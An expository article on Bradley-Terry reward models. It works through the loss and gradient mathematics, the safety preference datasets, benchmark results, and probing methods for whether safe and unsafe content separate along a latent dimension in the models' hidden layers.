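# Bradley-Terry reward models and latent safety dimensions in their hidden layers

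## How a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained, and what a latent safety dimension would be

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person (or sometimes another model) has marked the better answer in each pair. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers.

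Some annotator preferences concern safety. An annotator who prefers a refusal to instructions for making a poison is judging harm, but the training data record only which answer won. It is an open question whether the network learns to represent the difference between safe and unsafe content in its hidden layers, and whether the reward depends on that representation. This matters in practice because the reward alone does not show what produced it. A refusal might outscore the poison instructions because the network represents the harm in them, or merely because refusals tend to be short and polite. An assistant trained to produce high-scoring answers would inherit whichever basis the reward model used.

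### The formula of 1952

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons; Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Every item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is i's share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A wine of strength 3 beats a wine of strength 1 three times in four. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the scores can take any value, negative ones included, and the formula becomes

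P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In a reward model the items are answers, and a network computes their scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training objective by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the network weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair this comes to the Bradley-Terry loss:

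loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1.3, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1.3) = 0.786, or 78.6%. The loss, using the natural logarithm, is −log 0.786 = 0.241. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have produced a loss of 1.541. Two equal scores always produce a loss of 0.693. Adding 10 to both scores leaves their difference at 1.3, so the probability and the loss stay the same. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward, and zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad answers.

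These probabilities predict which answer people will prefer, so we can check them against people's choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, plots how often reward models picked the answer people preferred at each score gap. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, accuracy followed the sigmoid closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their score gaps implied.

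*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the formula's assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution that is the same for every prompt and every pair of answers. (Using a Gaussian instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model.) The assumption that the distribution is always the same looks doubtful where harm is at stake. People presumably disagree more about an answer on recreational drugs than about one on poisoning a colleague, so a single fixed spread of biases cannot fit both.

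### From a language model to a reward model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the hidden state. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, a large matrix called the word-prediction head turns a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

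To build a reward model, a developer takes such a network (the starting model, which may have had only pretraining or may already follow instructions), removes the word-prediction head and puts a reward head in its place. The reward head is a single vector w, as long as the hidden state h, and the score is their dot product:

r(prompt, answer) = w · h

Some implementations add a constant to each score, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the usual training step, as Lambert describes it, the developer joins the prompt and the chosen answer into one text, runs it through the network, and takes h from the last layer at the last token that isn't padding, often an end-of-text marker. Since the network reads from left to right, only the hidden state at that position can draw on the entire answer. The same prompt with the rejected answer goes through the same network and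 yields a second score. The difference between the scores determines the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts w, and normally every weight in the layers below it, to reduce the loss slightly. Most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

The hidden layers are of interest only because that update changes their weights. If training changed only w, the hidden states would be the same as the starting model's and could contain nothing learned from the preference data. Training all the weights makes such learning possible, but the loss depends on the hidden states only through the final score, so it has no term that directly rewards separating safe from unsafe text.

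There is also a statistical reason to look at hidden states. When the Bradley-Terry model ranks sports teams or chatbots in a public arena, each competitor plays many matches. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared with just one other answer, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate strength for every answer, and those estimates couldn't be used to score an answer the network has never seen. By 1973, statisticians were addressing this problem by computing each item's strength from its features. If the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. A reward head does this, with the hidden state as the list of features.

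Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model can converge on the true preference probabilities, but their proof treats the features as fixed and studies only the function applied to them. In ordinary training, the features also change. The proof therefore supports using the Bradley-Terry formula but does not show what happens inside the network.

### What the annotators judged

What a reward model learns about safety depends on what its annotators compared. The oldest of the few datasets that recur throughout the research is HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected in two parts. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers talked with a model about any task they liked, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful*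 response. Developers reverse these choices for training, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that the resulting preference model gives lower scores to more harmful responses. Over three rounds of collection, the helpfulness part grew to about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness part to about 44,000.

Bai and colleagues did not define harm for their crowdworkers and largely let them follow their own intuitions. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so the labels are noisy. The helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the data also conflict. Models trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other, although models trained on a mixture handled both, and larger ones did so better. A score unrelated to harm would be right on about 50% of harmlessness comparisons, so a score that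 does far worse must track something that correlates with harm and reward it, presumably because the more helpful reply to a request for a robbery plan is the one that provides it. The same loss can therefore produce a reward that rises with safety or one that falls with it, depending on the comparisons used for training.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from a group at Peking University that includes 166,800 comparisons between answers. In one portion, annotators decided separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful, and in another they gave a single overall verdict. The dataset also labels each of 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if annotators find it free of risk in all 19 harm categories, which range from endangering national security to animal abuse. Unsafe answers also get one of three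 severity grades.

Under the guidelines, annotators judge helpfulness without considering harm. In one of the guidelines' examples, a user asks how to steal corporate secrets, two answers offer the same burglary plan, and the shorter one wins for conciseness. Harmlessness comparisons can also favour an unsafe answer. In one example from the data, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers recommend phishing emails. Annotators labelled both answers unsafe, with severe harm, but marked the first as more helpful and the second as less harmful. Treating "chosen" as "safe" would therefore mislabel such pairs. Agreement between crowdworkers and researchers is 83.8%, higher than in HH-RLHF, but the tasks differ and the annotators could see GPT-4's recommended labels, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

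Both datasets are still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF and a 10,000-item version of PKU-SafeRLHF. The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuardMix in 2024 for training and testing moderation filters. Each item is labelled for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Because WildGuardMix contains labelled items rather than preference pairs, it is more useful for testing hidden states than for training reward models.

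RewardBench was the first benchmark for testing finished reward models and, according to Lambert, supplied a common infrastructure for doing so. It measures how often a model gives the better of two answers to a prompt the higher score. Its safety items include requests that an assistant should refuse and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, for which a refusal is the worse answer. A model that favored refusals based on keywords would fail on the harmless requests. Because RewardBench tests only outputs, models whose hidden layers work differently could achieve the same high accuracy.

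Scalar reward models are now used alongside two alternatives, rule-based checks and generative judges. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often grade an answer by checking the final result or running the code, and Lambert describes reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training. Harmfulness can rarely be checked this way. Generative judges, which are language models that write a critique and then a verdict, can grade a much wider range of answers, but sources from 2026 disagree about how well they perform. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, credit them with higher accuracy and robustness, but they cite earlier papers for the claim and are an Alibaba team that builds such judges. The same team found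 that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, so a written explanation is not a reliable guide to what produced a verdict. To repair the training of their judges, they added an auxiliary model that outputs a scalar score.

### Directions in hidden states, and three claims about safety

A hidden state h of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v · h gives the hidden state's position along it. A single axis rarely corresponds to a concept people can name, but a direction that combines many axes sometimes does. For example, French texts may lie towards one end of a direction and English texts towards the other. A latent safety dimension would be such a direction, or a small subspace spanned by a few directions, along which safe and unsafe content separate even though the model was not trained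 to predict safety labels.

The last clause excludes models such as the cost model that Ji and colleagues train alongside an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The cost model's loss includes a safe or unsafe label for each answer. These labels give its score a meaningful zero, which in their tests fell where human graders put the boundary between safe and unsafe. If safe and unsafe answers separate in the cost model's hidden layers, the training target explains it. A reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons is closer to being excluded, since its annotators did judge harm. But each comparison is relative, and the preferred answer may itself be unsafe, as in the database example, so training never labels any answer as unsafe.

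"Safe" can also describe either the prompt or the answer. Refusing a request for a bomb recipe is a safe answer to a harmful prompt, and a hidden state at the end of that text can depend on both. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not separate harmful from harmless answers, so WildGuardMix's separate labels for prompts and answers are useful.

Three distinct claims about such a dimension are easy to confuse: that safety is *readable* from the hidden states, that preference training *induced* it there, and that the reward score *used* it. For example, suppose the final hidden state has just two numbers, and the first is near +1 for every safe answer and near −1 for every unsafe one. Safety is then readable from the first number. If the starting model already had the same pattern, preference training did not induce it. If the reward head is w = (0, 1), the score is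 the second number, and the separation along the first doesn't affect it. If w = (1, 0), the score depends only on the first number, even if the pattern came entirely from pretraining. In a real network, it is harder to tell whether the score uses a direction below the last layer, because that direction can affect the score through all the layers that follow.

To test whether safety can be read from a reward model's hidden states, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the frozen states and report its AUROC. This is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly drawn unsafe item as more unsafe than a randomly drawn safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC on items not used to fit the probe is evidence that safety is readable, and the evidence is stronger if those items come from another dataset. A value near 0.5 is evidence against it,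 at least for linear structure. A high value that collapses once the safe and unsafe items match in length, topic and opening words also counts against it, because refusals often begin with an apology and the probe may have detected only that.

Claiming that training induced the separation requires comparing the reward model with the starting model at the same layer, on the same items, with the same kind of probe. A clear gain after preference training supports the claim, and supports it more strongly if reward models trained on shuffled labels, or on preferences unrelated to safety, show no such gain. If the starting model separates the items equally well, the claim fails however high the AUROC is. The result also depends on which checkpoint counts as the starting model. An instruction-tuned model may already have had safety training, and Bai and colleagues put their language models through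 a preliminary round of preference training before the human comparisons, so the starting model could be the one before or after that round.

Only an intervention can show that the score depends on the dimension. Researchers set chosen activations to zero (ablation), or replace them with activations from another input or another model (patching), and measure how much the reward changes. If removing the safety direction shrinks the score gap between safe and unsafe answers, but removing a random direction of equal size does not, that is good evidence that the score depends on the safety direction. A correlation between position along the direction and reward is much weaker evidence, because both might follow from a third property, such as a courteous tone. If the gap remains after ablation, that is evidence against dependence, but networks can carry the same information along several directions.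 In that case, the result rules out dependence on the removed direction only, and safety may still affect the score through the others.

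## What the loss requires of the hidden layers

The gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity, such as one weight or one entry of a hidden state, is the rate at which the loss rises as that quantity increases. An optimiser trains a network by moving the weights in the direction opposite to their gradient. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradients at the last layer can be derived in a few lines, and they show how preference training acts on the hidden states.

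### One vector at the last layer

Write h_c and h_r for the final hidden states of the chosen and the rejected answer, and d for the difference between their scores:

d = w · h_c − w · h_r = w · (h_c − h_r)

The loss is −log σ(d). The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The quantity 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model gives to the outcome that did not happen, which makes it a measure of prediction error. In the earlier example, where the chosen answer led by 1.3, the error was 0.214. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, it would have been 0.786. The chain rule then gives three gradients:

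gradient for w = −(1 − σ(d)) (h_c − h_r)

gradient for h_c = −(1 − σ(d)) w

gradient for h_r = +(1 − σ(d)) w

Since the optimiser moves against the gradient, it turns w towards the difference between the two states, moves the chosen answer's state along w, and moves the rejected answer's state the opposite way. A winning answer's final state is pushed along the same vector whether the answer won because it was safe, accurate or neatly laid out. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the loss gradient on the final state has no component in the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to w. A low loss requires only that chosen answers lie further along w than the answers they beat, so the model can achieve it without a safety axis distinct from overall reward.

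The optimiser adjusts weights, not hidden states. Every text passes through the same weights, so an update for one pair also shifts the hidden states of other texts, in directions these formulas do not give. The vector w also changes during training. Developers often initialise it with small random values, so the first gradients on the hidden states lie along a random direction. If w started at exactly zero, the hidden states would receive no gradient in the first step.

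Below the last layer, the gradient on a hidden state is w backpropagated through the layers above. Those layers are nonlinear, so the gradient's direction varies with the text. At layer 16, the gradients for an answer about poisons and an answer about Python may point in quite different directions, even though both lie along w at the last layer. The loss therefore allows a separate safety direction in the middle layers, but does not require one there either.

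### A two-feature example

Suppose the final hidden state has only two numbers, (helpful, safe), and training adjusts only the reward head's weights w, which start at (0, 0). The step size is 1, and the loss is averaged over pairs. All answers initially score zero, so the prediction error is 0.5 for every pair, and the first step sets w to half the average difference between the chosen and rejected states.

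| How chosen and rejected answers differ (helpful, safe) | w after one step |
|---|---|
| One pair by (1, 0), one pair by (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| All pairs by (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| All pairs by (1, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| All pairs by (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With the first dataset, the reward rises with safety. With the second, where the answers differ only in helpfulness, the safety weight stays at zero however long training lasts. With the third, where the more helpful answer is always somewhat less safe, the reward falls as safety rises. The loss and the features are the same each time, so the data alone determine whether the safety weight is positive, zero or negative.

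In the last row, the chosen answer is both more helpful and safer, so w comes out the same whether the annotators cared about helpfulness, safety or both. As Wang and colleagues point out, a preference label does not record which qualities decided the choice, so a Bradley-Terry model has to rely on patterns across many similar pairs. If there were a third axis for brevity, and every safe answer in the data were a short refusal, safety and brevity would get equal weights. Only pairs that contain long safe answers or short unsafe ones could make the two weights differ.

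So far, training has used existing features without creating any. Suppose training can also change the hidden states, starting from w = (0.25, 0.25). A pair that differs only in helpfulness then has a score difference of 0.25 and a prediction error of 0.438, so one step moves the chosen state by 0.438 × w, or about (0.11, 0.11), and the rejected state by the same amount in the opposite direction. The difference between the two states grows from (1, 0) to about (1.22, 0.22), so two equally safe answers now differ along the axis that used to represent safety alone. Training has moved the states apart in the direction of overall reward, and a probe reading the "safe" axis would now pick up some helpfulness.

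Real datasets mix these kinds of pair. Suppose the features are fixed again, and three pairs differ by (1, −0.5) for each pair that differs by (0, 1), close to the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. After one step w is (0.375, −0.0625), which slightly penalises safety. But the errors on the helpfulness pairs soon shrink, and the safety pair, which the model still ranks wrongly, makes up a growing share of the gradient. At the sixth step the safety weight turns positive, and from then on the model ranks all four pairs correctly. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that models trained on a mixture handled both parts of the data. The mixture works here only because some w ranks every pair correctly. If half the pairs differed by (1, −1) and the other half by (−1, 1), no w could.

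### When a low loss needs information about the prompt

Refusals create this kind of conflict because annotators prefer a refusal when the prompt asks for poison instructions and an answer when it asks for a bread recipe. Suppose the final hidden state had one number for whether the prompt is harmful and another for whether the answer is a refusal. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the harmfulness number cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. The remaining weight on refusal has the same sign for every prompt, so the reward head would favour refusals for every prompt or for none.

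To get a low loss on both kinds of pair, the network must compute a feature below the reward head that is high both for refusing a harmful request and for answering a harmless one. Some layer must therefore hold information about whether the prompt is harmful, or at least about something that correlates with harm in the training prompts. This information need not lie along a single direction, so the loss doesn't require a latent safety dimension. The starting model may also already contain the information, in which case training only has to make use of it.

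The requirement also disappears if refusals appear in the data only as the preferred response. A network can then rank all the refusal pairs correctly by scoring refusals above everything else, with no information about the prompt. Such a model would fail on the RewardBench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

### No common zero across prompts

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. It also proves that two rewards that differ by such a shift lead to the same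 optimal assistant in the usual set-up, where training penalises the assistant for drifting from its starting point. Developers therefore have little reason to correct the shift.

For anyone looking for a safety dimension, it matters more. Suppose a reward model scores one safe and one unsafe answer to each of 100 prompts. The safe answer always scores one point higher than the unsafe answer to the same prompt, but the prompts sit at levels ten points apart. The model ranks every pair correctly. Yet if someone pools all 200 answers and asks how often a randomly drawn safe answer outscores a randomly drawn unsafe one, the result is 0.505, barely above chance. (For n prompts it is 1/2 + 1/(2n).)

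Hidden states could follow the same pattern, with each prompt's answers offset by a different amount along w. A probe would then work if fitted to the difference between two answers to the same prompt, but not if fitted to single answers pooled from many prompts. All prompts share the same layers and the same w, which probably prevents anything this extreme. But pairwise data do not rule it out, so a low AUROC on pooled answers would not show that a reward model fails to distinguish safe from unsafe answers to the same prompt.

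Labels on single answers do fix a zero point common to all prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety reward model trained on single responses. For the safety model, the developers collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labelled each response safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The usual loss for such labels is −log σ(r) for a safe answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an unsafe one. The gradient at the last hidden state still runs along w, but training now pushes safe answers towards positive scores and unsafe ones towards negative scores. As with the cost model of Ji and colleagues, a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers in such a model is not latent.

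A developer can also train a dedicated safety model on pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one built on the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3, trained on adversarial prompts and comparisons in which expert annotators judged safety violations. Because the annotators labeled the pairs by safety, w in that model should come close to a safety direction for answers to the same prompt, though the loss still doesn't set a common zero for scores across prompts.

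Sun and colleagues propose two relevant changes. One is to train an ordinary classifier on single answers, each labeled by whether it won its comparison. This gives the score a zero, but the zero doesn't separate safe answers from unsafe ones, because an unsafe answer that beat a worse one is labeled a winner. The other is to compare answers to different prompts, which would put scores for those prompts on a common scale. They propose this for a different reason, which is to improve label quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in utility, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. In one of their examples, doubling the spread of utilities raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. It is less clear how an annotator should judge whether a refusal to explain poisoning is better than a good bread recipe.

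### What the scores converge to

Bradley-Terry theory describes the scores a model would reach with unlimited data. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated difference between two answers' rewards also converges to the true difference. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that annotators prefer the first answer. The factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 101 when 99% of annotators agree. The data therefore give a poor estimate of the size of the reward gap when annotators agree strongly, as they presumably do when comparing a refusal with poison instructions.

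Sun and colleagues argue that the size matters little in use. Picking the best of several answers requires only *order consistency*, meaning that the learned reward ranks answers in the same order as the true utility. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility does that. They show that both the Bradley-Terry loss and their classifier serve this aim. But order consistency, like benchmark accuracy, depends only on the scores, so it does not determine the hidden layers.

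Both results assume that a true utility exists. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar drop that assumption and start from the probability that annotators prefer one answer to another. They prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the annotators', averaged over the pairs the dataset compares. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If some set of scores can reproduce the annotators' probabilities exactly, training recovers those probabilities. Otherwise it only approximates them, and the approximation can hide real preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a refusal to a hedged answer, 70% prefer the hedged answer to full instructions, and 70% prefer full instructions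 to the refusal. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the score has a simple meaning. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ for chosen answers and p₋ for rejected ones, then

r(prompt, answer) = log [ p₊(answer | prompt) / p₋(answer | prompt) ]

up to a constant for each prompt. If a stock refusal makes up 60% of the chosen answers to some prompt and 5% of the rejected ones, its score is log 12, or about 2.5. Harm does not appear in the formula, only how much more often an answer occurs among winners than among losers. Developers can create this case deliberately, as Pukdee and colleagues note, by having one generator write the good answers and another the bad ones. The reward model then learns to tell two generators apart, and harmfulness is only one of the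 ways in which their answers may differ.

Disagreement between annotators is a further complication, but it may favour safety. When people with different tastes label the data, a single Bradley-Terry reward orders items by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an item beats a randomly drawn alternative. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) takes this result from earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues and applies it to annotators who want different things but share a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Its items are sequences of actions rather than texts. If every annotator ranks one item above another, that item also has the higher Borda count, so the learned reward preserves the ranking. Averaging partly cancels conflicting tastes but not a shared aversion. This is a good reason to expect rewards learned from a mixed crowd to put some weight on safety,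 provided the crowd shares the aversion. The low agreement between crowdworkers and researchers in HH-RLHF makes a shared aversion doubtful in borderline cases.

### Pairs that start far apart

When a reward model is trained on limited data in a single pass, the result depends on the size of the updates as well as on where the loss is lowest. The gradient for w is the prediction error multiplied by h_c − h_r, so for a given error, the update to the reward head is proportional to the distance between the two hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect and derives an upper bound on the updates to the layers below, which also grows with that distance. The bound assumes that a change in the weights affects two texts similarly when their hidden states are similar. Because an upper bound does not guarantee large updates for distant pairs, the paper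 also reports direct measurements of the gradients. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradients were larger where the states were further apart.

The effect favours safety pairs. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs in RewardBench lay closest together and received the smallest gradients, while safety and chat pairs lay much further apart. The two responses in a reasoning pair may be computer programs that differ in only one faulty line, while a refusal shares almost no words with a set of harmful instructions.

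In the two-feature example, suppose the safety pair differs by (0, 3) and the helpfulness pair by (1, 0). The first step gives w = (0.25, 0.75), three times as much weight on safety as on helpfulness. The safety pair now has a score difference of 2.25 and a prediction error of only 0.095, so the second step adds more to the helpfulness weight (about 0.22) than to the safety weight (about 0.14). Pairs whose features differ most have the most influence early in training, before the model has learned to rank them.

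The updates to the head are largest along differences that the hidden states already represent strongly. This suggests that preference training will tend to amplify a separation in the starting model before building a new one, so a safety dimension found after training may have existed in some form before it. A large distance between hidden states also does not show that harm separates them, because tone, length and vocabulary all contribute to the distance.

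Xie and colleagues treat the effect as a flaw and correct it with a variant of the loss called NormBT. NormBT weights each pair by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance, so closer pairs get more weight. They trained reward models from two small instruction-tuned models on two collections of 80,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

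| Starting model and training data | Safety, standard loss | Safety, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 78.0 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 81.7 | 84.2 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 82.4 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 89.9 | 88.8 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Reasoning accuracy rose in all four settings. Safety accuracy changed little in three of them and rose by 2.5 points in the other, even though NormBT reduces the weight of distant pairs. The extra weight that the standard loss gives safety pairs therefore seems unnecessary for ranking them correctly. It may still stretch the hidden states along the difference between refusing and complying, but accuracy scores would not measure this.

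### Alignment training as the estimation of a divergence

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious argument that alignment training must separate safe from harmful content because its losses estimate divergences, which measure how different two probability distributions are. One can compute many divergences by searching for the function that best distinguishes samples of one distribution from samples of the other. The better that function does, the larger the divergence. They observe that several alignment losses have this form, with the reward as the function and the chosen and rejected answers as the samples.

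They prove that the lowest achievable loss corresponds to a known divergence for KTO and BCO, two other alignment methods that train on single answers marked good or bad. They could not identify a known divergence that matches the Bradley-Terry loss, so they define a new one from it. The average loss cannot fall below 0.693 if chosen and rejected answers have identical distributions, but it can approach zero if the distributions never overlap. In a simulation with two bell curves moved steadily apart, the new divergence levelled off sooner than the three standard ones they compared. This happens because the gradient shrinks with the prediction error. Once the chosen answer leads by 5 points, the error is 0.7%, and the gradient is too small to separate the pair much further.

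To analyze the assistant, Haldar and colleagues assume that every prompt is either safe or harmful, and that for harmful prompts the chosen answer always refuses and the rejected one always complies. They call a training method consistent if the trained assistant gives more probability to answers that are more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. They prove that for any consistent method, a classifier can identify every harmful prompt from the assistant's answer probabilities. They also prove that KTO, BCO and their own method, KLDO, are consistent. They don't prove this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but argue for it on heuristic grounds and from the method's practical success.

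The theorem concerns the probabilities of answers, so the link to hidden states has to come from experiment. Haldar and colleagues trained five language models and measured the distance between the clusters of hidden states for safe and harmful prompts, which grows as the clusters overlap less. DPO increased the distance in four models, from 1.17 to 4.10 in the clearest case and from 1.14 to 1.20 in the weakest, and slightly reduced it in the fifth. KLDO produced a larger distance than DPO in all five. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) later used the same measure on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and also found more separation after alignment. The ranking of methods in the first study agrees with the theory, but the study compares each trained model only with the same model before training. It has no control trained on data unrelated to safety, so some of the increase could come simply from learning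 to follow instructions.

Treating chosen and rejected answers as two distributions also works for a reward model with a scalar head, since the loss is the same, and the early levelling off applies too. The ratio in the consistency condition is the one inside the logarithm in the formula of Pukdee and colleagues, so under their independence assumption a reward model learns this ratio as its score. However, the "chosen" and "rejected" distributions match "safe" and "unsafe" only if annotators consistently chose safe answers over unsafe ones, which isn't the case for pairs in which both answers are unsafe or for preferences about helpfulness alone.

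The conclusion about prompts applies less well to reward models. An assistant starts its answer right after the prompt, so its hidden state at that point must already help determine whether it refuses or complies. A reward model receives the finished answer, and its loss depends on the final hidden state after that answer, so the loss doesn't similarly require the model to separate harmful from safe prompts at the end of the prompt.

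Haldar and colleagues recommend data in which safe prompts come with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one, and this advice also applies to reward models. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, switching from ordinary preference data to this kind increased the distance between safe and harmful prompts by 15% under DPO and by 133% under BCO. For a reward model, such pairs remove the shortcut of always scoring refusals highest, so a low loss requires information about the prompt. They do not remove every shortcut, because every refusal in their dataset is the same predefined sentence. A reward model trained on it could learn to recognise that sentence and might treat a refusal in other words quite differently.

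## Probes on trained reward models

The Bradley-Terry loss allows a latent safety dimension but does not require one, so only measurement can show whether trained reward models have one. The broadest measurements come from MRMBench, a benchmark that fits probes to the hidden states of 35 public models, most of them reward models. Many of its probes were trained too briefly, so their results understate what the hidden states contain.

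### How a probe works

Probing starts with texts that people have labelled, such as prompt-answer pairs marked harmful or harmless. The researcher runs each text through the finished reward model without changing its weights and saves one hidden state per text, from a chosen layer and token. The usual choice is the last layer at the last token, because the reward head computes the score from that state. The saved states then serve as inputs to a small classifier. A linear probe consists of a weight vector v and a constant b, and it gives harm the probability

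P(harmful) = σ(v · h + b)

Training adjusts only v and b. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts not used in training.

These held-out texts are essential because a linear probe can memorise its training data. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,097 points, even if their labels are random. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

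High probe accuracy on held-out texts shows that harm, or something correlated with it, can be decoded from the hidden states. It does not show that preference training produced the separation or that the reward depends on it. The probe's direction v could even be orthogonal to the reward head's weight vector w.

A linear probe on the last layer has the same form as the reward head, so it can reuse the head's weights. If harmless answers tend to get higher rewards, setting v = −w already separates them from harmful ones to some extent. A successful probe at that layer may therefore have found only the overall reward. A stricter test would remove each hidden state's component along w and fit the probe to what remains.

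### Control tasks

Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the test texts share features with the training texts that a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with probes that predicted which of 45 parts of speech a word was from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They compared this with a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

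A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. A probe with more capacity can therefore match a simpler one on the real task while relying more on memorised words.

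Selectivity on parts of speech rose when the probes were trained on fewer sentences, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags. Stopping training early made little difference on that task, but it helped the neural-network probes on the task of predicting grammatical links between words.

Hewitt and Liang also found that accuracy can be misleading when comparing layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but those on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe there relies on it. Probes on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors still reached 96.3% accuracy, so high accuracy may owe little to the network's training.

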